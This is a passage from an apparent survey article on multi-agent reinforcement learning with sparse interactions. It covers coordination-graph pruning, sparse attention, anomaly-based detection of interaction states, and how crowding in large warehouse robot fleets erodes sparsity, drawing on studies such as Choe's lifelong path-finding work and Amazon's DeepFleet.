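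The best share of edges to drop ranged from 30% on Gather to 90% on Sensor, and Wang and colleagues had to find it by trial and error for each task. The share is also fixed across states, which they listed as a limitation. Ten robots that are all far apart keep as many edges as ten robots at a crossroads, which is odd for a method that adapts to the situation.

On two StarCraft maps, CASEC beat the complete graph by a large margin, but it also used a new action representation. Its network learns to represent each action by its effects, so every experience improves the estimates for all actions. When the complete graph used the same representation, it caught up after 5 million steps. Without the representation, CASEC's learning broke down on one map, because errors in the payoff estimates led to wrong edges, which made the estimates worse. Most of the final gain on StarCraft therefore came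 from the action representation, and sparsity mainly saved training time.

### Edges that hold the graph together

Järnefelt, Kallel and D’Eramo (2024), in *Cyclicity-Regularized Coordination Graphs*, pointed out that choosing the highest-scoring edges one by one can create cycles, which make message passing less accurate, and leave some agents with no edges at all. Their method, KINGS, removes edges in a few rounds. It favours edges that connect otherwise separate parts of the graph and penalizes those that close a cycle.

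A test on 1,000 random graphs with 11 agents compared KINGS with CASEC's rule for removing edges. When KINGS had removed all but ten of the 55 edges, no cycles were left and message passing always found the best joint action for the pruned graph. With CASEC's rule, message passing was wrong more than 5% of the time. The test doesn't measure how much the team loses by removing edges.

On MACO, KINGS did better than CASEC overall. On Gather, they performed about equally well, but KINGS kept 40% of the edges and CASEC kept 70%. On two StarCraft maps, VDN and QMIX did well without any edges, and Järnefelt and colleagues found no apparent benefit from sparsity.

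Keeping the graph connected makes sense when everyone's plans depend on everyone else's, as on Gather, but less sense in a building where pairs of robots meet at separate doorways. Keeping ten robots connected would take at least nine edges at every step, even if none of them were near each other.

### Ignoring what another agent sees, or what it does

An agent can take another agent's position into account without the two choosing their actions jointly. With a fixed right-of-way rule, a robot only needs to see whether the other robot is there. Without one, as at the crossroads, the two must also agree on who goes. Selecting which information an agent uses is therefore a different problem from selecting edges for joint decisions.

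Böhmer and colleagues' second experiment isolated the need for information from other agents. One predator could catch a prey alone, but the catch earned 1 or lost 1 depending on a coin toss at each step, and only an agent near one corner of the grid could see the result. With a complete graph, one agent could watch the corner while the others hunted, because each payoff depends on two agents' observations. Methods that gave every agent only its own observations did much worse.

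CASEC needs more information than its smaller graphs suggest. Dropping an edge reduces the messages that agents exchange while choosing actions, but CASEC must first use both agents' histories to score the pair.

*S2RL* (Luo, Kuang and colleagues, 2022) applies sparsity to the information each agent uses. Its agents use attention, a network component that gives each thing an agent observes a weight and combines them using those weights. The usual formula, softmax, never gives a weight of exactly zero. For three enemies with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, it gives about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. S2RL also uses a variant called sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero. Here the threshold is 1.25, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the third enemy is left out of the combination.

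Luo and colleagues found that using sparse attention alone disrupts training. Early in training, the network hasn't yet learned what is important, and an agent that ignores something too soon may never learn that it matters. S2RL therefore computes values with both sparse and ordinary attention, and trains the shared parts of the network on both. The agent acts on the values from ordinary attention, so it never completely ignores anything it sees.

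On a hard StarCraft map with six units against eight, S2RL combined with QMIX won about 80% of battles, while plain QMIX learned practically nothing. But plain QMIX had no attention. In a fairer comparison, where both versions had ordinary attention, the sparse part still helped, mostly in the middle and later stages of training. This gain may not be due to sparsity, because S2RL also had a second set of values to learn from. Testing a version with two ordinary attention branches would show whether sparsity was responsible. The battles are also crowded, so they test whether an agent can pick out the important enemies, but not whether it can tell when teammates are irrelevant.

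Attention can also help agents decide together. In *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper on a similar predator-prey task, agents that combined their observations through a learned graph did better than all the other methods tested. A central network that received everyone's observations in one long list failed when lone attempts carried a penalty, so more information was not enough without a structure for using it.

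That structure need not be sparse. *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* (2023) describes a single agent whose network models how objects affect each other, with a link between every pair of objects. Two ways of restricting the links to objects that were currently interacting brought no significant improvement. A large enough network can learn to ignore a link. However, objects don't learn or make decisions, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents.

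### Interactions as anomalies

Some neural methods still rely on a designer to specify where agents interact. *SIPOMDPLite-Net* (2022), a planner built as a neural network, takes an indicator of the interaction states as input and uses a single-agent model in all other states.

*Multi-Agent Sparse Interaction Modeling is An Anomaly Detection Problem* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find the states that require coordination. If interactions are rare, almost everything an agent experiences follows the rules of its own single-agent problem. A network that learns to predict an agent's next local state and reward from its own state and action will therefore learn mainly these rules, and its prediction will be wrong when another agent interferes.

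Their detector resembles a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and then tries to reconstruct it. Data unlike most of what it was trained on is reconstructed badly. The size of the error serves as the signal:

$$D = \lVert s'_i - \hat{s}'_i \rVert^2 + (r - \hat{r})^2$$

where $\hat{s}'_i$ and $\hat{r}$ are the predicted next local state and reward. If a robot expects a reward of −1 for entering a doorway but collides and receives −20, the second term alone is 361. Unlike CQ-learning, the method needs no solo training and no count of rewards for each state.

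The agent then receives $D$ as an extra reward, which encourages it to return to states where other agents affect it and practise there. Li and colleagues tested this method on Hallway and three StarCraft maps. They reported that it identified the interactive states on Hallway, led agents to explore them more, and improved performance on both benchmarks.

The detector can flag randomness as interaction. If a move to the next cell succeeds 80% of the time, even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, wherever the other agents are. The extra reward may also encourage collisions, since in the doorway example it is largest when the robots collide. It has to be small, or shrink during training, to keep the robots from learning to collide.

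StarCraft is a strange test for this idea. When ten marines fight eleven, the team's reward depends on what all the allies do at almost every step, so a large prediction error may reflect something other than an interaction, such as a rare event. Hallway is a better test, because each agent moves along its own corridor and the others matter mainly at the end.

### Too few examples of what matters

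All these methods get little data from the states where the agents interact. In the doorway problem, the interaction area has 9 of the 441 joint states. If the robots visited all the states equally often, a typical training batch of 32 stored steps would contain, on average, fewer than one from this area, and a step with both robots in the doorway would turn up about once in 14 batches. A network that ignored the other robot would predict the next reward and the next move correctly in 440 of the 441 states. Learning the remaining state would do little to reduce the average error that training minimizes.

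The shortage gets worse as the robots improve, because robots that have learned to avoid each other stop producing examples of what happens when they don't. Böhmer and colleagues' failed runs had a similar cause. Once the predators had learned not to attempt a catch, the payoff network received no more examples of successful catches.

One remedy is to train more often on the rare steps from the interaction area. If these steps appear 25 times as often as they naturally would, their share rises from 2% to about a third. The steps have to be selected by their joint state, not by their outcome. When both robots try to enter the doorway, they collide 64% of the time. Repeating only the collisions 25 times would raise the apparent collision rate to 98%, and the robots would become too cautious.

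The other remedy is to visit these states more often. Li and colleagues' extra reward does this, and recent work offers alternatives. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward agents for influencing rarely explored parts of the state and for jointly sustaining their influence on the same part. This can help when several agents must keep working on the same thing, such as pushing a heavy box. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) directs exploration towards joint behaviour that requires coordination, instead of having each agent cover its own surroundings evenly. It also calculates each agent's separate contribution, so that agents don't all explore the same thing. Both papers report faster or better learning in tasks with sparse rewards, though such tasks don't necessarily have sparse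 interactions.

*Influence-Salient Coordination Shaping for Scalable Cooperative MARL*, presented in 2026, gives agents extra reward for choices that strongly affect what happens next. It treats "loosely coupled routines" as a failure of learning. But warehouse designers usually want loose coupling, and a reward for influence could teach robots to get in each other's way. Whether the extra reward helps depends on whether the task requires teamwork.

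### Recent graphs and groups

Fan, Yu and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient Collaboration via Graph Modeling in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replaced pairs of agents with overlapping groups. Their network, f-MAT, is a transformer, which is built around attention. In each layer, every group collects information from its members and then passes a summary back to them. On a 12 × 12 grid of traffic gates with one group per row and column, this takes 288 links between agents and groups, while ordinary attention would compare 144 × 144 = 20,736 pairs.

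They compared f-MAT with MAT, a transformer in which every agent has access to everyone's observations, with a less centralized version called MAT-dec, and with MAPPO, a standard method in which agents act on their own observations. On the larger grids, MAT-dec and MAPPO reached only about 65% to 75% of f-MAT's reward. On an 8 × 8 grid, f-MAT reached a similar level to MAT-dec and MAPPO in about half their training time. On a simulated area of Monaco with 28 traffic lights, f-MAT matched MAT and needed about three fifths of the training time of MAPPO and MAT-dec.

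The network saves work by summarizing other agents rather than ignoring them, so these gains don't come from sparse interactions. Traffic on the grid flows through a row only if all its gates line up, so agents depend on their whole row or column at every step. Two layers let information travel along a row and then down a column, so with full-length groups every agent can get information about every other. In Monaco, Fan and colleagues formed the groups largely at random, and when they used two groups, each had about 20 of the 28 lights. Part of the network's speed at run time comes from choosing all actions at once, while MAT chooses them one after another.

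Their power-grid tests come closer to showing that ignoring other agents helps. MAT did best with six generators but worst with 20, where f-MAT was among the best. Fan and colleagues suspected that irrelevant observations had confused MAT. But MAT-dec also takes in every agent's observations, and it did well. It differs from MAT in how it turns those observations into actions, so the problem may be that MAT makes each agent's action depend on the others' actions. f-MAT's groups also never change with the state, and Fan and colleagues left changing graphs and learned groups for future work.

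Complete graphs remain competitive. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use one in a task where agents must cover targets without colliding. For each pair of agents, their network learns one payoff for covering targets and another for collisions, and the designer can adjust the balance between them after training. With three agents, the method covered 70% to 82% of the targets at 93% to 99% safety, a combination that none of the five comparison methods reached, including QMIX, MAPPO and Böhmer and colleagues' graph. With ten agents, MAPPO matched its coverage at some settings, though less reliably. Since Böhmer and colleagues' graph was also complete, the improvement came from separating the two payoffs. The experiment doesn't test how well the method works in more crowded conditions, because the agents shrink as the team grows, so that ten take up no more space than four.

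Zhang, Chen and colleagues use influence between agents to choose the edges in *Influence Enhanced Sparse Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and Gupta, Hare and colleagues learn the structure of the graph in *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *Sparse Action-Dependent Policy Iteration under Coordination Structures* is a theoretical study of agents that choose in turn, each knowing the actions of only some of the others. It defines an equilibrium for such agents that is stronger than a Nash equilibrium and shows that this equilibrium can be globally optimal in problems with a coordination graph. If a team knew which dependencies to keep, it could then drop the others without giving up the best joint policy.

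Teams of language models now use similar selection. In *HELENA* (2026), each agent has a role and a private memory, and sparsemax picks the records relevant to the current task. The system uses the outcomes of earlier tasks to learn which records to retrieve. A separate step decides which agents run and which exchange messages in each turn.

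## Crowded warehouses: when interactions stop being rare

The automated warehouse is the standard example of sparse interactions. Zhou and colleagues introduced NegoSI with the example of robots that need to consider each other only when they meet at a crossroads, but they simulated at most three robots in a warehouse with 208 free cells. Real fleets are far larger. *Deploying Ten Thousand Robots* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions Amazon centres with more than 4,000 robots.

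### How often robots are in range

Suppose $n$ robots stand at random positions on an open floor with 10,000 cells, and two robots affect each other if they are at most two cells apart along each axis. The cells in range of a robot, including its own, form a 5 × 5 block of 25 cells. Ignoring the edges of the floor, any other robot is in this block with probability 25/10,000 = 0.0025. On average, a robot therefore has $0.0025(n-1)$ others in range, and the fleet has $0.0025\,n(n-1)/2$ interacting pairs.

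| Robots | Others in range of one robot | Chance that a robot has nobody in range | Interacting pairs in the fleet | Chance that no pair interacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.1 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 12 | Below 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 1,250 | Practically zero |

With 100 robots, each robot is alone more than three quarters of the time, but almost every joint state the fleet reaches includes an interaction. The fleet's interactions would not count as sparse if sparsity required them to cover only a small part of the joint state space.

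Melo and Veloso's formal definition avoids the problem because it compares each interaction area with the joint states of only the robots involved. Any two robots are in range of each other in only 0.25% of their joint states. But that figure is the same for a fleet of 1,000, where a robot has at least one other in range 92% of the time. Anyone who describes a large fleet's interactions as sparse should therefore report how many others a robot typically has in range, or how large the interacting groups are.

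The number of robots in range also determines which algorithms are suitable. Melo and Veloso's Coordinate action reveals the position of one other robot. That is usually enough in the fleet of 100, where a robot has two or more others in range about 3% of the time, but not in the fleet of 1,000, where it has two or more in range 71% of the time.

### Groups that merge

Interactions also form chains, so a robot's group can include others well out of its range. If a robot has $d$ others in range on average, and $d$ is below 1, its group has on average at most $1 + d + d^2 + \dots = 1/(1-d)$ members. For the fleet of 100, this bound is 1.33. It no longer applies at about 400 robots, when $d$ reaches 1. According to percolation theory, the study of how random clusters join up, a single group can stretch across the whole floor once robots occupy about 16% of the cells, or roughly 1,650 robots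 in this example.

Choe (2026) measured such merging in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, using simulated fleets whose robots receive a new goal whenever they reach one. Throughput here is the number of goals the whole fleet reaches per time step. Choe's groups are narrower than those in the calculation above because they link robots only if they may occupy the same cell next and the expected number of robots trying to enter that cell is close to one or higher. The table shows the results for a warehouse of 33 × 57 cells, including the shelves. Online GGO is an earlier method that adjusts the penalty for travelling along each stretch of floor according to recent traffic.

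| Robots | Average size of the largest group | Links across the group | Throughput: Choe's policy, best setting | Throughput: Online GGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| 700 | 50 | 18 | 9.66 | 7.97 |
| 800 | 315 | 54 | 7.33 | 7.37 |
| 900 | 456 | 61 | 5.59 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 676 | 69 | 3.94 | 5.59 |

When the fleet grew by a seventh, from 700 to 800 robots, its largest group became six times as large. In warehouses of the same size, Choe's policy had a throughput of 9.17 with 400 robots and less than half that with 1,000.

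Choe attributes the decline to how the robots share out cells. The policy first gives each robot a probability for every move, then repeatedly penalizes moves into cells that too many robots are likely to choose. Each repetition passes the adjustment on to robots competing for the same cells, so a long chain of competing robots needs many repetitions. During training, the largest group averaged only about four robots, and 48 repetitions were enough.

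Tests on a map of 256 × 256 cells partly support this explanation. Going from 16,000 to 20,000 robots increased the average size of the largest group from 33 to 3,641. With 20,000 robots, using 4,608 repetitions instead of 288 raised throughput from 41.3 to 54.1, but the computing time per step rose from 24 to 301 milliseconds. A fleet of 12,000 had already reached 54.5 on the same map, so adding 8,000 robots did not raise throughput. Crowding also leaves robots less free space, which more computing cannot fix, and this may be why Online GGO also declined.

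### Shortest routes lead to the same crossroads

Robots in a warehouse don't spread out evenly, because they all have to visit the same workstations and use the same aisles. Suppose the 100 robots spend half their time in a compact area of 500 cells around the workstations. A robot in this area then has about 2.5 others in range, as many as it would have in an evenly spread fleet of 1,000. The number of interacting pairs rises from 12 to about 65, even though the fleet and the floor are the same size.

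Learning produces some of this crowding. Untrained robots wander and rarely meet. As each robot learns its shortest route, more of them arrive at the same crossroads. If some of them then learn from collisions to take a detour, they may start to meet other robots somewhere else. A list of interaction states that was right early in training can therefore later include states that no longer belong and miss new ones. A list that a designer draws up by watching robots that follow a different policy can have the same errors.

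Robots can't remove a bottleneck by taking turns at an intersection. A cell holds one robot per time step, so if one in five deliveries passes through a particular cell, the fleet can complete at most five deliveries per step, however well the robots coordinate there. To exceed that limit, some robots have to use another route, or the designer has to change the warehouse layout. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) changes the layout. It adds up the shortest paths of single robots to estimate congestion at each location, relates the peak congestion to a bound on throughput, and optimizes the layout accordingly.

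Robots can also learn traffic rules that make meetings less disruptive. Choe trained policies that took into account either one or four steps of each robot's possible routes, and tested them with 400 robots in the small warehouse. With one step, robots entered narrow passages from both ends and turned back when they met, and 12.3% of robots leaving a passage did so from the side they had entered. With four steps, this fell to 7.1%, and throughput rose from 8.38 to 9.17. In one passage that Choe examined, nearly all the traffic then ran in one direction. No designer had specified this, and the preferred direction could change with the traffic.

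This resembles the corridor problem that FCQ-learning was meant to solve, where robots have to decide at the entrance who goes first. A one-way convention settles this for every arriving robot, so no pair has to learn about each other. Choe suspects that such conventions explain the higher throughput, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from other benefits of looking further ahead.

### A hundred agents in separate rooms

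Exact joint planning can work for a large fleet when groups stay small. In a 2025 paper, DeWeese and Qu demonstrated this with 100 agents moving through a set of rooms. Each agent received a reward of 100 for reaching its randomly assigned exit and a penalty of 500 if it came within one cell of another agent. Agents could see three cells ahead.

DeWeese and Qu calculated joint values in advance for groups of up to three agents. Larger groups have too many joint states for this, so they use a shortcut in which each agent picks a move towards its exit with probability 0.8 and a random move otherwise. The group redraws all the moves until none collide.

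Over 1,000 steps, the agents reached 7,705 exits and never collided. The least successful agent reached 67 and the most successful 86, so no agent got stuck. The average group had 1.15 members, and the largest had seven. Groups of four or more made up only 0.9% of all groups. Because they are larger, they accounted for at least 3% of the agents' moves, but the shortcut was still rarely necessary.

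The layout contributed a lot to this. An agent leaving a room went to a waiting space, where it couldn't collide with anyone, and entered the next room only once the area around the entrance was clear. No room held more than 13 agents. The simulation shows that joint planning for small groups is enough when something else keeps the groups small. In a warehouse without such waiting spaces, the queues would form in the aisles.

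### Ten thousand robots

Learned policies based on local interactions have already handled large fleets. *PRIMAL2* (2020) introduced a decentralized policy, tested with up to 2,048 robots, in which robots observe their surroundings and follow conventions for using corridors. More recent work makes it possible to study when local information is no longer enough.

SILLM, by Jiang and colleagues, gives each robot a learned policy with a view of 11 × 11 cells and lets nearby robots exchange information. It has three separately trained versions that differ in their route guidance. The first uses only shortest distances to the goal. The second adds fixed preferred directions of travel, like one-way lanes. The third plans routes around current congestion. Choe compared the three versions with other methods in fleets of 10,000 robots. The table shows throughput on five of the six maps.

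| | Warehouse | Sorting centre | Berlin streets | Random, 10% obstacles | Random, 20% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots per free cell | 26% | 18% | 21% | 17% | 19% |
| PIBT (local priority rules) | 19.1 | 32.5 | 14.9 | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| LLLG (planning with local guidance) | 17.6 | 42.3 | 19.5 | 54.8 | 45.9 |
| SILLM, shortest distances | 27.3 | 42.9 | 19.2 | 53.7 | 44.1 |
| SILLM, preferred directions | 42.3 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
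| SILLM, congestion-aware routes | 35.4 | 39.4 | 30.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| Choe's policy | 42.3 | 44.2 | 33.0 | 54.2 | 47.5 |

Preferred directions raised SILLM's throughput by 55% in the warehouse, and congestion-aware routes raised it by 57% on the Berlin map. On the open map with few obstacles, neither helped, and LLLG did best of all with local guidance. The maps differ much less in density than in how much planning for the whole floor helps. That benefit seems to depend on whether robots have to squeeze through a limited number of passages. When two robots meet in a narrow aisle, they hold up every robot behind them, whereas on an open floor one can go around the other, so the delay doesn't spread.

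The wrong guidance can do harm, though. On the map with 20% obstacles, preferred directions cut SILLM's throughput by about a quarter.

Choe's own policy uses one neural network for the entire floor. The network takes in the map and the current traffic and scores each possible move from each cell. All robots share these scores, but each combines them with its preferred routes to its goal. The network runs once per step however many robots there are, and the whole policy took less than 9 milliseconds per step on each of these maps. The network learned on small maps with at most 140 robots.

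Choe also compared the number of goals each robot reached with the number it could have reached on an empty floor. In the warehouse, the average was 94% with 10,000 robots on the floor, even though, by the earlier calculation, robots at that density would almost always be within range of each other. So even constant interactions can have little effect on deliveries if the traffic is well organized. PIBT's robots, which resolve conflicts with local rules one step at a time, completed less than half as many deliveries in the same building.

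On the Berlin map, the figure was only 62%, and 0.6% of the robots reached no goal in 2,500 steps, though most of these kept moving. On a map of Paris, Choe's policy averaged 33.2 goals per step over 2,500 steps but only 23.4 over 10,000, as congestion built up in what appears to be a large dead end. The congestion occurred with only some training runs, and policies retrained with a learning rate that decreased towards the end of training avoided it. Short tests can therefore miss congestion that takes thousands of steps to develop.

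Other comparisons show that layout matters. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (Arita and Okumura, 2026) reports that LLLG clearly outperformed earlier methods with 1,000 robots on a random map of 64 × 64 cells, where robots fill roughly 30% of the free space. On a large warehouse map, a version of PIBT that follows congestion-aware routes was particularly effective. So local planning can cope with high density as long as there are enough alternative routes.

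*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) uses a neural network to set the priority order of all the robots. In light traffic on one warehouse map, the learned order did about as well as the strongest conventional planner. In heavy traffic, that planner's performance dropped sharply, and the learned order did better than all the search methods tested. PIBT ran fastest but had lower throughput, which the paper attributes to its lack of lookahead.

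A fleet could also try more communication between neighbours. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) argues that robots should exchange several rounds of messages before each move, so they can revise their intentions in response to one another. If each round carries information one link further, a few rounds are enough for a group of four. In Choe's most crowded warehouse, where the largest group was 69 links across, the same few rounds would carry information only a small part of the way.

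### What Amazon's models needed to see

In *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics tested how much of a warehouse floor a model needs to see to predict how robots will move. The researchers trained four kinds of neural network on records from Amazon's warehouses, then had each predict 60 seconds of movement on seven floors over seven days that it had not seen in training.

| Model | What it takes in | Parameters | Position error | Congestion error |
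|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | The whole floor as a network of connected locations | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's history plus the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

The congestion error compares the predicted and actual shares of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. If they really lost 20%, an error of 3.4% would mean a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%, and the image-floor model's error would mean a prediction of 57%.

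The robot-centric model did best on both measures with about a ninth as many parameters as either of the two largest models. Amazon's researchers concluded that giving every robot a view of the whole floor uses parameters inefficiently, and that models do better if they represent local interactions and let the effects spread. This result, from some of the world's busiest robot fleets, supports the idea behind sparse interactions that what a robot does next depends mostly on what is near it.

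The researchers warned that differences in size make the models in the table difficult to compare directly. The robot-centric model trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data, and the robot-floor model on only 700,000. The graph-floor model isn't purely local, since it covers the whole floor and has a component for long-range effects. It predicted congestion less accurately than the robot-floor model, which was also the best of the four at predicting when robots would load and unload.

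Predicting a robot's next move is also easier than choosing a good one. A central coordinator had already given the robots in the data their goals, and the model only had to predict how they moved toward those goals. A model that takes 30 neighbours as input can learn that a robot slows down behind a queue without learning whether another aisle would have been faster.

Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities, and that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. Durham (2025) wrote in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* that the models can already help assign tasks and route robots around likely congestion. To avoid congestion, a robot needs a forecast for places it hasn't reached yet. The robot-centric model can produce this forecast only by starting from the positions of all the robots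 and predicting their moves together, step by step.
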